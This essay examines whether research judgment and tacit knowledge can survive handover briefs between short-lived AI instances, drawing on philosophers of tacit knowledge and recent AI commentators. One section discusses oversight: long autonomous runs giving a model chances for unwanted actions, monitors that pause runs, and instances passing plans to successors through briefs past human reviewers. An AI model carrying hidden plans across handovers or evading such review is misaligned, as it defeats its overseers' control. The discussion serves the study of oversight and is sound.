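# Tacit knowledge and research judgment in briefs for short-lived AI instances

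## What a research brief has to carry

A research brief is a written account of an unfinished project for whoever takes it over. When a doctoral student graduates or an engineer moves to another team, the newcomer can usually still call the person who wrote the brief. AI systems now do part of AI research themselves, in separate runs that each start with no memory of earlier ones, so they have only the brief and its accompanying files to connect one run to the next. A researcher who spends months on one problem learns which odd results matter, which ideas lead nowhere and how long to persist with an approach that isn't yet working. How much of that knowledge outlasts a run depends on how much the writer can put into words.

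### Instances, context windows and handovers

A language model consists mostly of a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Developers freeze the weights when they release the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling the model afterwards that it did a good job does not change them. The article compares such a model with Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin: "All he can do is check his notes."

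An instance is one run of a model. It starts with what training put into the weights, including a good deal of textbook knowledge about how to do research, but has no memory of earlier runs beyond what people or programs give it to read. During the run, the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this a "working memory". Instructions, documents, the results of every program the model runs and the model's own output all take up room in the window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words).

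When an instance's context window fills up, work can continue in two ways. In compaction, the system replaces the long working record with a shorter summary, and the same run continues without whatever the summary left out. Alternatively, the run ends and a fresh instance starts with a brief. VentureBeat describes a system of the second kind that Anthropic built for programming, in which a first agent sets up the environment and each later agent makes some progress and leaves files for the next.

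A research project could run the same way. The first instance reads the research question, prepares code and data, runs a few experiments and saves the results. Before it ends, it writes a brief describing what it tried, what it found and what it would do next. Its successor reads the brief, opens the files it needs, continues the work and revises the brief. The successor cannot ask its predecessor what a puzzling sentence meant. If each instance does about as much as a person does in a working day, a three-month project involves about sixty handovers.

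Anthropic's current models have context windows of a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages at the rate given in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam requires an 80% success rate and estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete then falls to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with four hours for the best model on the benchmark tasks of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

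All these lengths measure human working time, not how long an instance can run. METR (2026) has tried to clear up this confusion about its own measure. A three-month project is also more than sixty one-day tasks. Benchmarks use self-contained tasks with a clear right answer, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks in real workplaces depend on one another and the goal may shift as people work. A brief has to preserve the links between the tasks.

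Even with a million-token window, an instance that takes over a long project may need a brief, because the trace, the full record of what its predecessor did and saw, may not fit. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* presents it as a benefit of the window that the whole trace of a long-running agent fits and nobody has to summarize it. That seems right for a run of some hours. But a customer quoted on the same page uses more than 100,000 tokens on a single search through logs and source code, and ten such searches would fill the window. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows.

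Developers can keep the trace in storage and let the successor look things up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adopts this design because it is hard to know in advance which parts of the record later work will need. This helps, but the successor still has to know that there is something to look for and where to look.

### Reasons to keep instances short-lived

Some of the shortness is a technical limit, and it may go away. A developer might want to keep it anyway.

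An instance that ends after a few hours has little time to pursue a plan of its own. The best support for worrying about longer runs comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which reports on the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI concluded that such persistence gives a model "more opportunities to take unwanted actions". It also found that its models remembered their instructions less well on long runs, and that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved. A shorter run limits each of these problems.

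Handovers also give people regular chances to step in. A brief is written in ordinary language, so if the successor receives nothing else, a human reader sees everything one instance passes to the next and can remove a bad assumption or restore a forgotten instruction.

OpenAI's report is evidence that long runs are dangerous, but weaker evidence for using short-lived instances as the remedy, because the company addressed the danger without shortening the runs. It trained the model to remember instructions better, added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and then restored limited access. Short-lived instances can also pass plans on, since one can write a plan into its brief and its successor may treat it as part of the assignment. The protection is then only as good as the human reader's understanding of the brief. A person can check five pages at every handover but not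 2,500, so the reviewer needs a short, plain brief even though the successor would benefit from a full one.

When an instance ends, any judgment it has not passed on is lost. A successor without that judgment repeats experiments that its predecessor had good reason to abandon, spends days on noise, or drops a promising line of work at the first setback. Small losses add up over many handovers. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of judgment has a 95% chance of surviving each handover and that nobody rediscovers it once it is lost. Its chance of surviving sixty handovers is 0.95^60, or about 5%. At 99% per handover, the chance is about 55%. This calculation overstates the loss for anything already written down, since a successor can copy a sentence unchanged. It fits better where each writer has to reword the judgment or forgets that it was worth mentioning.

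A successor with good judgment could make up for some of the loss, but recent reports give only modest grounds for relying on that. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgment and experiment planning among the things OpenAI's agents still do poorly. Neither test involved a handover, but both bear on how much a successor could work out for itself, and so on how much the brief must supply.

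### Facts, reasons and judgment

A brief may hold three sorts of thing, and they don't travel equally well.

Facts are what someone did and what resulted, such as an experiment's settings, its score and the location of the data. A program can record much of this automatically.

In *Context Anchoring* (2026), Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how the reasons for decisions get lost in long sessions with AI programming assistants, in his experience before the decisions themselves do. An assistant may keep to the decision to use one kind of database but, having lost the reasons for it, propose organizing the data in a way that suits the kind the team rejected. The finished code doesn't show the rejected options either. Garg recommends a document of under fifty lines that lists each decision with its reason and the rejected alternative, followed by the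 constraints, the open questions and the state of the work. He reports that with this document, a new session needed thirty seconds to pick up what had taken forty-five minutes of conversation. This is one practitioner's experience with one piece of software, without a comparison group, but the format shows fairly well what a careful brief looks like.

Giving the reason for a decision helps a successor tell when to reconsider it. "We dropped this method" rules the method out for good. Adding "because it needed more memory than our machines had" lets the successor try it again when better machines arrive.

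Research judgment is the ability to tell which results, anomalies and leads deserve further work. Garg's document has no column for it, and it isn't obvious what such a column would contain. A researcher can record a verdict, for instance that a certain dip in a curve is harmless, but that settles only the one dip, and the next odd curve her successor meets will be different. Some of this judgment may be tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that nobody has put into words or that nobody can. A brief could still pass on part of it by giving reasons for the verdicts, if those reasons are general enough to cover cases the writer never met.

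### An invented example

The following case is invented, including all its numbers.

A researcher has spent three months testing a classifier, a small program that scores how likely a language model's answer is to be deceptive. The classifier reads the model's internal activity, which is the set of numbers the model computes at each stage, or layer, of its calculation while producing an answer. Her test set holds 4,000 answers from one model. For half of them, she instructed the model to lie about something it demonstrably knew. At its best setting, the classifier catches 84% of the lies and wrongly flags 20 of the 2,000 honest answers. She is about to leave, and an AI instance will take over. She has six items that bear on what the instance should do next.

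1. **A setting that always fails.** When she trains the classifier on activity from the model's first two layers, it does no better than a coin toss. She has tried this fourteen times, with different amounts of data, and got the same result each time.

2. **A dead lead with a known cause.** A dead lead is a line of inquiry that someone has tried and judged not worth pursuing. She trained the classifier on a second collection of answers, taken from role-play conversations, and it caught 97% of the lies there. On her main test set the same classifier was close to useless. The lies in the role-plays turned out to be about twice as long as the honest answers, and the classifier had learned to detect length. When she cut all the answers to the same length, the advantage disappeared.

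3. **A dead lead that nobody can explain.** Averaging the scores of several classifiers, each reading a different layer, ought to help, because their errors should partly cancel out. She spent three weeks on it. Every combination caught fewer lies than the best single classifier. A colleague rewrote the program from scratch and got the same result. She gave up, and neither of them knows whether the failure concerns averaging, this model, or any attempt to combine layers.

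4. **An anomaly she ignores.** Eight of the 20 false alarms come from questions about dates, although such questions make up only a tenth of the honest answers. She has known about this since the second week and has never looked into it. If someone asked, she would say that it looks like the sort of thing that goes away with more data.

5. **An anomaly she thinks important.** Three other false alarms have higher scores than any of the 2,000 lies. The answers are correct, and she can find nothing strange in their wording. They make no visible difference to any average. If she were staying, she would give them her next two weeks. Her explanation to a colleague was that they "don't look like mistakes".

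6. **A habit she hasn't noticed.** After each experiment, before she looks at the average score, she opens twenty or so of the model's raw answers and reads them. In the fifth week she saw in this way that the model had refused to answer a third of the questions and that her program was counting the refusals as honest answers. She remembers the error and would mention it in a brief. The reading doesn't strike her as a method, and it would not occur to her to mention it.

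A successor that ranked the two anomalies by count would start with the dates, which she ignores, because they account for eight false alarms and the anomaly she cares about accounts for three. She can prevent that with one sentence. It is much less clear that any number of sentences would lead the instance to sort the next pair of anomalies as she would have. Her habit of reading twenty raw answers before the average is easy to write down as an instruction, but somebody has to realize that it belongs in the brief, and a successor that follows it may still not see what she would have seen in the same answers.

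The example understates the difficulty for a real chain of instances, because this researcher worked through all three months herself and remembered the early failures when the three strange scores appeared. In a chain of sixty instances, each would have seen about a day of the work, and perhaps none would have formed the judgment in the fifth item.

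## Philosophical arguments about how far knowledge can be put into words

The researcher in the invented case could say only that three of her false alarms "don't look like mistakes". Either she hasn't found the words for what she sees in them, or it can't be put into words. Philosophers have argued since the mid-1940s about how far knowledge can be put into words. Their examples are mostly bicycles, chess and swimming, so their arguments may not all hold for someone who has hours, rather than a fraction of a second, to decide what to do next.

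### Attending from clues to a whole

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to the philosophy of science, began with perception. When a person looks at his finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger towards his eye, he sees it swell. Without the paper, the finger seems to keep its size. The paper hides the things at the edge of his visual field, which he evidently uses to judge the finger's size without looking at them.

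Polanyi called this kind of awareness of a clue "subsidiary" and our awareness of the finger itself "focal". In his phrase, we attend *from* the clues *to* the thing. The argument from there is roughly as follows.

1. Skilled performance and recognition rest on many particulars of which the person has only subsidiary awareness.
2. Subsidiary awareness may not be enough to identify a thing. A cyclist can keep his balance while having no idea, or a wrong idea, of how he does it, and most of us can't say how we recognize a face.
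3. So the skilled person can't list the particulars.
4. A list from somebody else would not give a learner the skill, because the particulars do their work only when a person attends from them to the whole.
5. Even a written rule works only for someone who understands and applies it, and that understanding is again tacit. Hence "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable."

His example for the fourth step is the formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to cycle by memorizing this formula. Attending to the particulars can even spoil a skill someone already has, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and falters. Polanyi held that scientific discovery works the same way. The scientist starts with a vague sense that certain facts belong together, and cannot specify how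 he came by it.

The third step is about the person who has the skill, so other people may still be able to list the particulars. Somebody wrote down the bicycle formula, for example. A colleague who sat beside the invented researcher for a week would notice that she reads raw answers before she looks at averages, whether or not she could describe the habit herself.

The bicycle example also proves less about the fourth step than it seems to. A learner can't use the formula because she would fall over before she could measure the angle, do the division and turn the handlebars, but a machine with a sensor could. Someone deciding whether to spend two weeks on three odd scores has time to consult a formula, if there is one. Polanyi's medical students, who struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, are a closer comparison because speed isn't their difficulty. But his evidence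 is that students need the practice, and he only asserts that this kind of training conveys something that words or pictures couldn't.

He also describes a person who learns a driving manual by heart and then tries to follow it at the wheel. The skill starts from the text, which drops to the back of the driver's mind as the skill grows. I think the argument supports the claim that readers of any written account have to practise, but it leaves open how much.

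Polanyi is remembered for the line "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2020) calls it his manifesto and adds that its exact meaning is hard to state. Management writers who followed Nonaka and Takeuchi took it to mean that firms hold knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been yet. Haridimos Tsoukas objects that this reverses the argument, since Polanyi thought the tacit part of knowledge was essentially beyond words. Tsoukas reads Polanyi correctly, but Polanyi may still have been wrong about what can be put into words.

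Polanyi argued that nobody could recognize a good problem without some tacit foreknowledge of its solution. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) recount the reply of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, that a searcher needs only a test that recognizes a solution and a procedure that generates candidates, with rules of thumb to guide the search. They argue that programs for playing Go and proving theorems have since supported Simon about the test and the generator, but not about the rules of thumb, because these programs guide their search with a mass of learned numbers that nobody can put into words. Simon's answer also depends on having a test for solutions. Mathematicians have proof checkers, but the researcher has no comparable way to check whether her three scores are worth two weeks.

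### The regress of rules

Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), argued from logic instead of perception. He opposed the "intellectualist", who believes that acting intelligently means considering some true statement and then acting on it. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart but still plays badly, because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it or can't see how it applies.

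The intellectualist may reply that the poor player still doesn't know when and how to use the maxims. But if the clever player tells him this in a further maxim, he has to apply that one at the right moment and in the right way too, and he may be as bad at this as he was before. The same problem arises with each maxim added, so knowing how to apply a maxim can't consist in knowing more maxims.

Ryle concluded that a teacher can tell people truths but can teach them a method only through exercises, accompanied by criticism and examples. He counted scientific method among the things experts "cannot tell us" and can only show. In his view, a scientist is primarily someone who knows how to settle certain sorts of questions, and only secondarily someone who has found out many facts.

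In the same address, Ryle concedes a lot to writing. He says it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. Cookery books and logic textbooks do this, and they help people who are still learning; he calls such rules "banisters for toddlers". He also treats giving advice as a separate skill, which requires the abilities to abstract, express and impress. A good cook may therefore write a poor recipe, and an AI instance could likewise be good at research but bad at writing briefs.

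Philosophers still disagree about whether the regress works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* separates several versions. The simplest needs three assumptions:

- Whoever does something uses her knowledge of how to do it.
- This knowledge consists in knowing some statement.
- To use her knowledge of a statement, she must first contemplate it.

Contemplating is itself something she does, so the same assumptions apply to it, and she never gets started. Carl Ginet rejected the assumption that she must contemplate what she knows in order to act on it. A person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without needing to think about that fact. Later versions of the argument assume only that she must use the knowledge in some way. Intellectualists answer that Ryle's own know-how then falls into the same regress, because she has to use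 that as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends him by pointing out that he was attacking the idea of an inner act of considering truths, which is narrower than the view modern intellectualists hold.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a brief, because its reader does have to consider the statements on the page. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives a version of the regress that fits this case. To follow instructions that involve a screwdriver, a person must know what a screw is and how to use the tool. If every skill needed its own instructions, the series would never end, so people must exercise some skills without instructions. This seems correct, but it only shows that a reader must already have some skills. A maxim that is useless to Ryle's poor player may be very useful to a decent one, and a successor that runs on the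 same model as its predecessor starts with the same trained abilities.

### Knowing a way to do it

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the position that Ryle had attacked. They held that a person knows how to do something if there is a relevant way of doing it that she knows is a way for her to do it (summarized in Rusu 2025, *Practical Modes of Presentation*). In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) accepts the surprising consequence that people know how to swim solely because they know facts about swimming. If so, research judgment is the same kind of thing as the other facts in a brief.

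Philosophers call the obvious objection the sufficiency problem. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells her pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She is right, and the pupil believes her. He now knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he may still be unable to swim.

Stanley and Williamson answer that the pupil knows the fact under the wrong mode of presentation, or way of thinking about it. A person can know the same thing in two ways without connecting them, as when a visitor knows a street from a map but doesn't recognize it when he is standing in it. On this view, the swimmer thinks of the way to swim in a practical mode, while the pupil thinks of it only as something he has watched.

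Whether text can convey a practical mode depends on what such a mode is, and critics complain that nobody has explained this. If it is just whatever distinguishes swimmers from onlookers, the theory has only renamed Ryle's know-how, and a brief would convey the fact without the mode. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that practical modes don't solve the sufficiency problem.

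Stanley later tried to do without them. He suggested that the pupil knows only how he could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state. It seems that she would still drown, though it's unclear how far to trust an intuition about so strange a case. Mary resembles a successor reading its predecessor's trace, which has the same abilities and a complete record but no memory of the work.

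Carlotta Pavese's reply to the complaint of obscurity is more useful for people who write instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her proposal to model practical thinking on computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a given machine can execute. Likewise, a person thinks of a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can carry out.

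On Pavese's account, text can convey know-how, but only to some readers. "Beat the egg whites until stiff" is enough for someone who can beat eggs and tell when they are stiff. "Read twenty raw answers before you look at the average" consists of steps that a language model can perform. "Follow up whatever looks odd" ends in a step that the successor may not be able to perform well, and writing it down doesn't change that. So Pavese, who thinks know-how is knowledge of facts, and Ryle, who denied it, place much the same condition on a text. Its explanations have to end somewhere, and the reader must already be able to do what they leave unexplained.

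### Learning from worked examples

Physics students often report that they have read a chapter, understood it perfectly and still can't solve the problems at the end. Thomas Kuhn emphasized this complaint in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He observed that the difficulty usually goes away when the student sees the new problem as like one they have already met.

Newton's second law, f = ma, is his main example. It looks like a finished statement, but Kuhn calls it a law-sketch, because it changes its form from one problem to the next:

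- For a body in free fall it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where s is the distance fallen.
- For a simple pendulum of length l it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²), where θ is the angle of the string.
- For two coupled oscillators it becomes a pair of equations, and for a gyroscope the resemblance to f = ma is harder still to see.

A student can't tell from the three letters in f = ma which features of an unfamiliar apparatus are the forces and which are the masses. He learns that from what Kuhn calls exemplars, the concrete solved problems that members of a field work through in training and later meet in its journals.

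Researchers do the same. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see this motion as like a pendulum's. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealized ones, held together by bonds he could imagine releasing in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by imagining each particle of water rising separately, as Huygens's pendulums did. All three solutions use the law "Actual descent equals potential ascent", a sentence Kuhn calls "virtually impotent" when taken by itself. A reader who knows every word still has to learn what counts as a descent in a tank of water.

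The physicist can't fully say how the problems are similar, and Kuhn advises against looking for a complete answer. This is because he thinks seeing a likeness works like perception, and people look for criteria only afterwards, if at all. He offers this as a hypothesis about vision and admits that talk of "seeing" forces or electric currents is partly a metaphor. So he makes a good case that scientists do learn from examples, but a weaker one that no full set of criteria could exist. He also didn't find such knowledge mysterious. A whole community shares it, and he was experimenting with a computer program to investigate it.

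Kuhn is more useful than Polanyi to someone writing a brief, because many exemplars are already written down. He argues against relying on definitions and rules, which are only one kind of text. But students have to work through the problems themselves, and reading the solutions isn't a substitute. A brief could imitate this by describing past anomalies and keeping their outcomes in a separate file, so that the successor has to judge each one before seeing what happened.

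Kuhn also argues that scientists share values such as accuracy and consistency but apply them differently when they judge anomalies. Einstein found an inconsistency in early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve it. Kuhn thought such differences useful. Most anomalies go away, and a community that treated every one as a crisis would get nothing done, but there would be few or no revolutions if nobody risked treating one that way. If something similar holds within a single project, there may be no one correct verdict to record in the researcher's brief on her three strange scores or on the false alarms about dates that she ignores. If sixty instances in a row each copy the previous verdict, none of them acts on a different one.

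### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist who had studied why laboratories sometimes can't copy a new technique from instructions alone, thinks explicit knowledge, rather than tacit knowledge, needs explaining, because things have gone along through nearly all of history without anyone telling anyone anything. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), reviewed at length in Taber's *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), divides tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid.

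Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state with a bit more effort. They may assume the listener already knows it, not realize the listener needs it, or prefer to keep it to themselves. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to walk, depends on the human body and brain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins describes individuals as parasites who feed on it.

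Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, give a scientific example of collective tacit knowledge. When experimenters report conflicting results on a new question, other scientists can choose between the results only by judging which experimenters are competent. Scientists learn to judge this by mixing with other scientists.

Taber objects that relational tacit knowledge isn't tacit at all, because one person knows the thing explicitly and the other simply doesn't know it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks it deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. This kind matters most to someone trying to improve a brief, because better questions can bring it out.

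Collective tacit knowledge has drawn heavier criticism. Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge* that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, which doesn't require knowledge that belongs to a group as such. Taber adds that if people can detect the cues for what is appropriate, somebody could in principle write those cues down and program them into a machine. Collins denies this on the grounds that the knowledge is located in society, but that is close to the claim in dispute.

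The researcher's feeling about her three scores also fits badly into the scheme. It isn't a bodily skill like walking, and no community shares it, since she alone has spent three months with the data. With more effort, she might or might not be able to put it into words. Calling it somatic because it is somewhere in her brain would make everything she knows somatic.

### Saying it by pointing

In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton reject two principles. The first is that people can put all knowledge fully into words that don't depend on context, and the second is that there is some knowledge nobody can articulate. Polanyi's readers tend to deny the first and so feel bound to accept the second, which Gascoigne and Thornton think is a mistake.

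Their argument starts from the word "knowledge". If an expert has tacit *knowledge*, there must be something that she knows and could get right or wrong. This is a real restriction, as two episodes that Taber mentions show. Robert Millikan, measuring the charge of the electron, dismissed many runs of data without giving substantive reasons, and his result was much closer to today's value than it would have been if he had kept those runs. When two chemists announced cold fusion, many laboratories reported replicating it, and most later withdrew their reports. Presumably Millikan and the scientists at those laboratories all felt sure of their judgment. A hunch that nobody can explain may be knowledge or a mistake, and the person who has it can't always tell which.

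The argument continues that an expert can express whatever she knows when the situation is in front of her. A cook with a chicken on the board can say "you cut it like this", and the words have a definite meaning for anyone watching. But she can't put the same thing in general terms for a reader who isn't there. Thornton (2022), in *Tacit knowledge*, therefore describes tacit knowledge as practical and specific to a situation, but still structured by concepts. This also separates him from Collins, who asks what can be communicated by "strings", meaning physical things with patterns on them, such as a page of print or a radio signal. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, replies that the use of words or signs is what distinguishes explicit knowledge.

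The case of the swimming pupil is a problem for this view too, at least if articulating something is supposed to pass it on. The instructor pointed and said "that is a way". The statement was true and the pupil understood it, but he still couldn't swim. "Like this" helps only a learner who can tell which features matter in what the expert points at. Polanyi had made the same point about students in practical classes, who must find the characteristic features of a specimen by their own effort.

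Still, Gascoigne and Thornton's point makes a practical difference to briefs for AI research. The cook's demonstration ends when she leaves the kitchen, but the researcher's "this" is a piece of text with a score attached, which she can save in a file. Her successor can then read "answers like these three, and unlike these eight" with all eleven answers in its context window, whereas a brief about a physical apparatus could not include the apparatus itself.

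### What each position predicts for a brief

The positions differ on what a written account can convey. Pavese's proposal appears with Stanley and Williamson's theory because their theory alone leaves that question open.

| Position | Merely unwritten | Needs examples or practice | No text would carry it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polanyi | Results, and rules that somebody has worked out | Recognizing a kind of case | The act of combining clues into a whole |
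| Ryle | Truths, and maxims for people still learning | Methods | The ability to apply a maxim well |
| Stanley and Williamson, with Pavese | Steps that the reader can already carry out | Steps that the reader can't yet carry out | Nothing, for a reader with the right abilities |
| Kuhn | Laws and definitions | Which problems are alike | A complete list of the respects in which they are alike |
| Collins | Relational knowledge | Somatic knowledge | Collective knowledge |
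| Gascoigne and Thornton | Whatever general terms can express | Whatever takes a "like this" | Nothing, if the reader has the situation at hand |

None of these philosophers would expect the researcher to have trouble passing on her first dead lead, the classifier that had learned to detect length, because she can state what happened and why. The failure of averaging is harder to pass on because it is unexplained. She can write "averaging several layers didn't work", but when her successor thinks of a new way to combine layers, it will have to decide whether that sentence covers it. This is Ryle's problem of application, and a second sentence about how to apply the first would raise the same problem.

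The researcher's habit of reading twenty raw answers is relational knowledge in Collins's sense, because she could state it if asked. What she notices while reading may be tacit in Polanyi's stronger sense.

The positions differ most clearly on the three strange scores, where their predictions are specific enough to test. If Kuhn is right, past anomalies sorted into those that mattered and those that didn't should help a successor more than a page of criteria. Polanyi would expect little benefit until the successor had worked through the cases itself. Gascoigne and Thornton's view suggests attaching the three answers. Ryle's view suggests that adding maxims will stop helping well before the successor judges as well as she did. Collins would look for the remaining failures in decisions about whom to trust, such as whether a colleague's rewritten program counts as an independent check.

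## Arguments about whether written notes can replace learning in an AI system

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that notes can't replace learning because an AI instance ends and its successor has only the notes. Ryle's chess pupil, by contrast, could keep playing until the maxims began to make sense to him.

### A chain of saxophone students

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student gets one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes. Patel thinks no child would learn to play this way, and that users have no other way to teach a model.

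Patel restated the argument in 2026 in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In this version, an infinite queue of beginners waits outside the music hall, and each student has a whole session and writes her own notes. Patel still holds that "there's no sequence of text they could write together" that would let a later student play well on her first try. He expects the same to be true of many skills AI systems will need at work.

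The second version resembles a chain of research instances, but playing the saxophone is a bodily skill. The player adjusts her lips and breath within a fraction of a second, and Collins would class her knowledge as somatic. An instance deciding whether to pursue an odd result works in text and can take its time.

That doesn't refute the argument, because Patel's own evidence comes from desk work. He has spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. When he writes an essay with a model, its first suggestions are bad. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph improve, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next session.

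When a model picks up a person's taste from paragraphs he has rewritten, it learns from text that he can paste into the next session. A copy of everything in the context window would do even better. Because the weights are frozen, the model's internal state at any point in a run depends only on the weights and the contents of the window. A fresh instance given the same contents reaches the same state, apart from small numerical differences. A saxophone student, by contrast, can't acquire another student's lip technique by reading a record of her lesson. For a single run, then, the complete trace always passes on everything the instance learned. It is uncertain whether a much shorter text would do, and what happens after many runs, say sixty, when the traces no longer fit in one window.

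The successor is already skilled too, so a fairer comparison might be a chain of professional saxophonists who each rehearse the same difficult new piece for a day and leave a marked-up score. The tenth player would probably do better on her first try than the first player did, because she already knows how to do what the marks describe. The marks would not help with a technique that none of the players had. So it matters whether a long research project mostly requires skills the instances already have or skills they would need to learn.

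Patel also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undoes a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. Garg described the same failure. This is good evidence that summaries leave out reasons, but not that the reasons can't be written down, since one more sentence in the summary would have prevented the failure. Patel himself expects text summaries to be least brittle in software engineering, and much of AI research is software engineering.

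### More context

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Dwarkesh Patel in August 2025 with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning while in use. Lambert agrees that language models won't do this the way people do, but he doesn't think they need to, just as aircraft builders didn't need to copy birds. He calls what Patel describes "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argues that models lack the context of a person's job because nobody has collected it in a form they can read. By one model's estimate, everything Lambert has published on Interconnects comes to about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in an existing context window, though he says he has never tried it.

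An archive of Lambert's finished posts would not show a model which drafts he abandoned or why, and in research that is much of what a successor needs. A program can record everything an AI instance reads and does, including its abandoned attempts, so Lambert's diagnosis fits a chain of instances better than it fits a newsletter writer. But he makes an exception for harder work, such as novel biological research, which he says requires behaviour that models must learn from scratch through training.

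His remedy also needs long context windows. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth of context lengths at thirtyfold per year and treats very long contexts as one way to approach continual learning. The largest commercially available windows haven't grown nearly that fast recently. Lambert said in 2025 that Claude and Gemini already had windows of a million tokens or more, and Anthropic's current models have windows of a million.

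### Learning that changes the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people who propose longer context windows or better notes have misunderstood what is missing. He distinguishes information, such as the current state of a project, from knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about a subject. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, a program that became expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a career. Both change as they learn. Byrnes says no set of notes would let a fifteen-year-old skip those twenty years.

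Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on text that contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then puts several textbooks on the subject into its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

His reason is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, with each layer building on the results of the layers before it. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, the model must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. If none of this is in the weights, the model has to work it all out in a single pass, which may not have enough layers. It can write down intermediate conclusions, but on the next pass these are more text about matrices, which it has to read with the same weights. A human student's brain changes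 as she studies, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week may be easy by the fourth.

Critics of the argument reply that writing does help with this, because it feeds the results of the last layers back to the first. They add that training might teach a model to phrase its conclusions so that its early layers can absorb them quickly. Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and he sees no reason why the model's own should work better, but nobody has run his experiment.

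*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment that comes somewhat close. Models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little available training data, one after the other from text in the context window. With the standard method, the model lost much of the first language after reading the second. A modified model, which updated some of its weights as it read, kept almost all of it. This suggests that a model can learn something new from text in its context window, but may lose it as more text is added. The model was small by current standards, and translation may depend less than linear algebra on building new concepts on top of one another.

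Byrnes's argument is a bigger problem for some projects than for others. The researcher in the invented example uses ideas found in any current model's training data, such as layers, classifiers and false alarms. Her new knowledge is a sense of how this particular classifier goes wrong. If that sense combines familiar ideas in a new way, a successor may be able to get it from a page of notes. But Byrnes would expect the page to fail if she has spent three months building up a series of new distinctions, each of which makes sense only in terms of earlier ones. He would also say that a complete trace would not solve this, because it passes on only what an instance learned, and the instance may have learned much less than she did.

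### Better notes from better models

*Prosaic Continual Learning* is optimistic that written notes can replace learning. It proposes that an instance finish each task by writing a few short notes, which every later instance keeps in its window, and detailed documentation, which later instances can search when they need it. Many programmers already work this way, with mediocre results that the post attributes to models not yet being very good at writing or using notes. Some models pay too much attention to notes and bring them up when they are irrelevant to the task.

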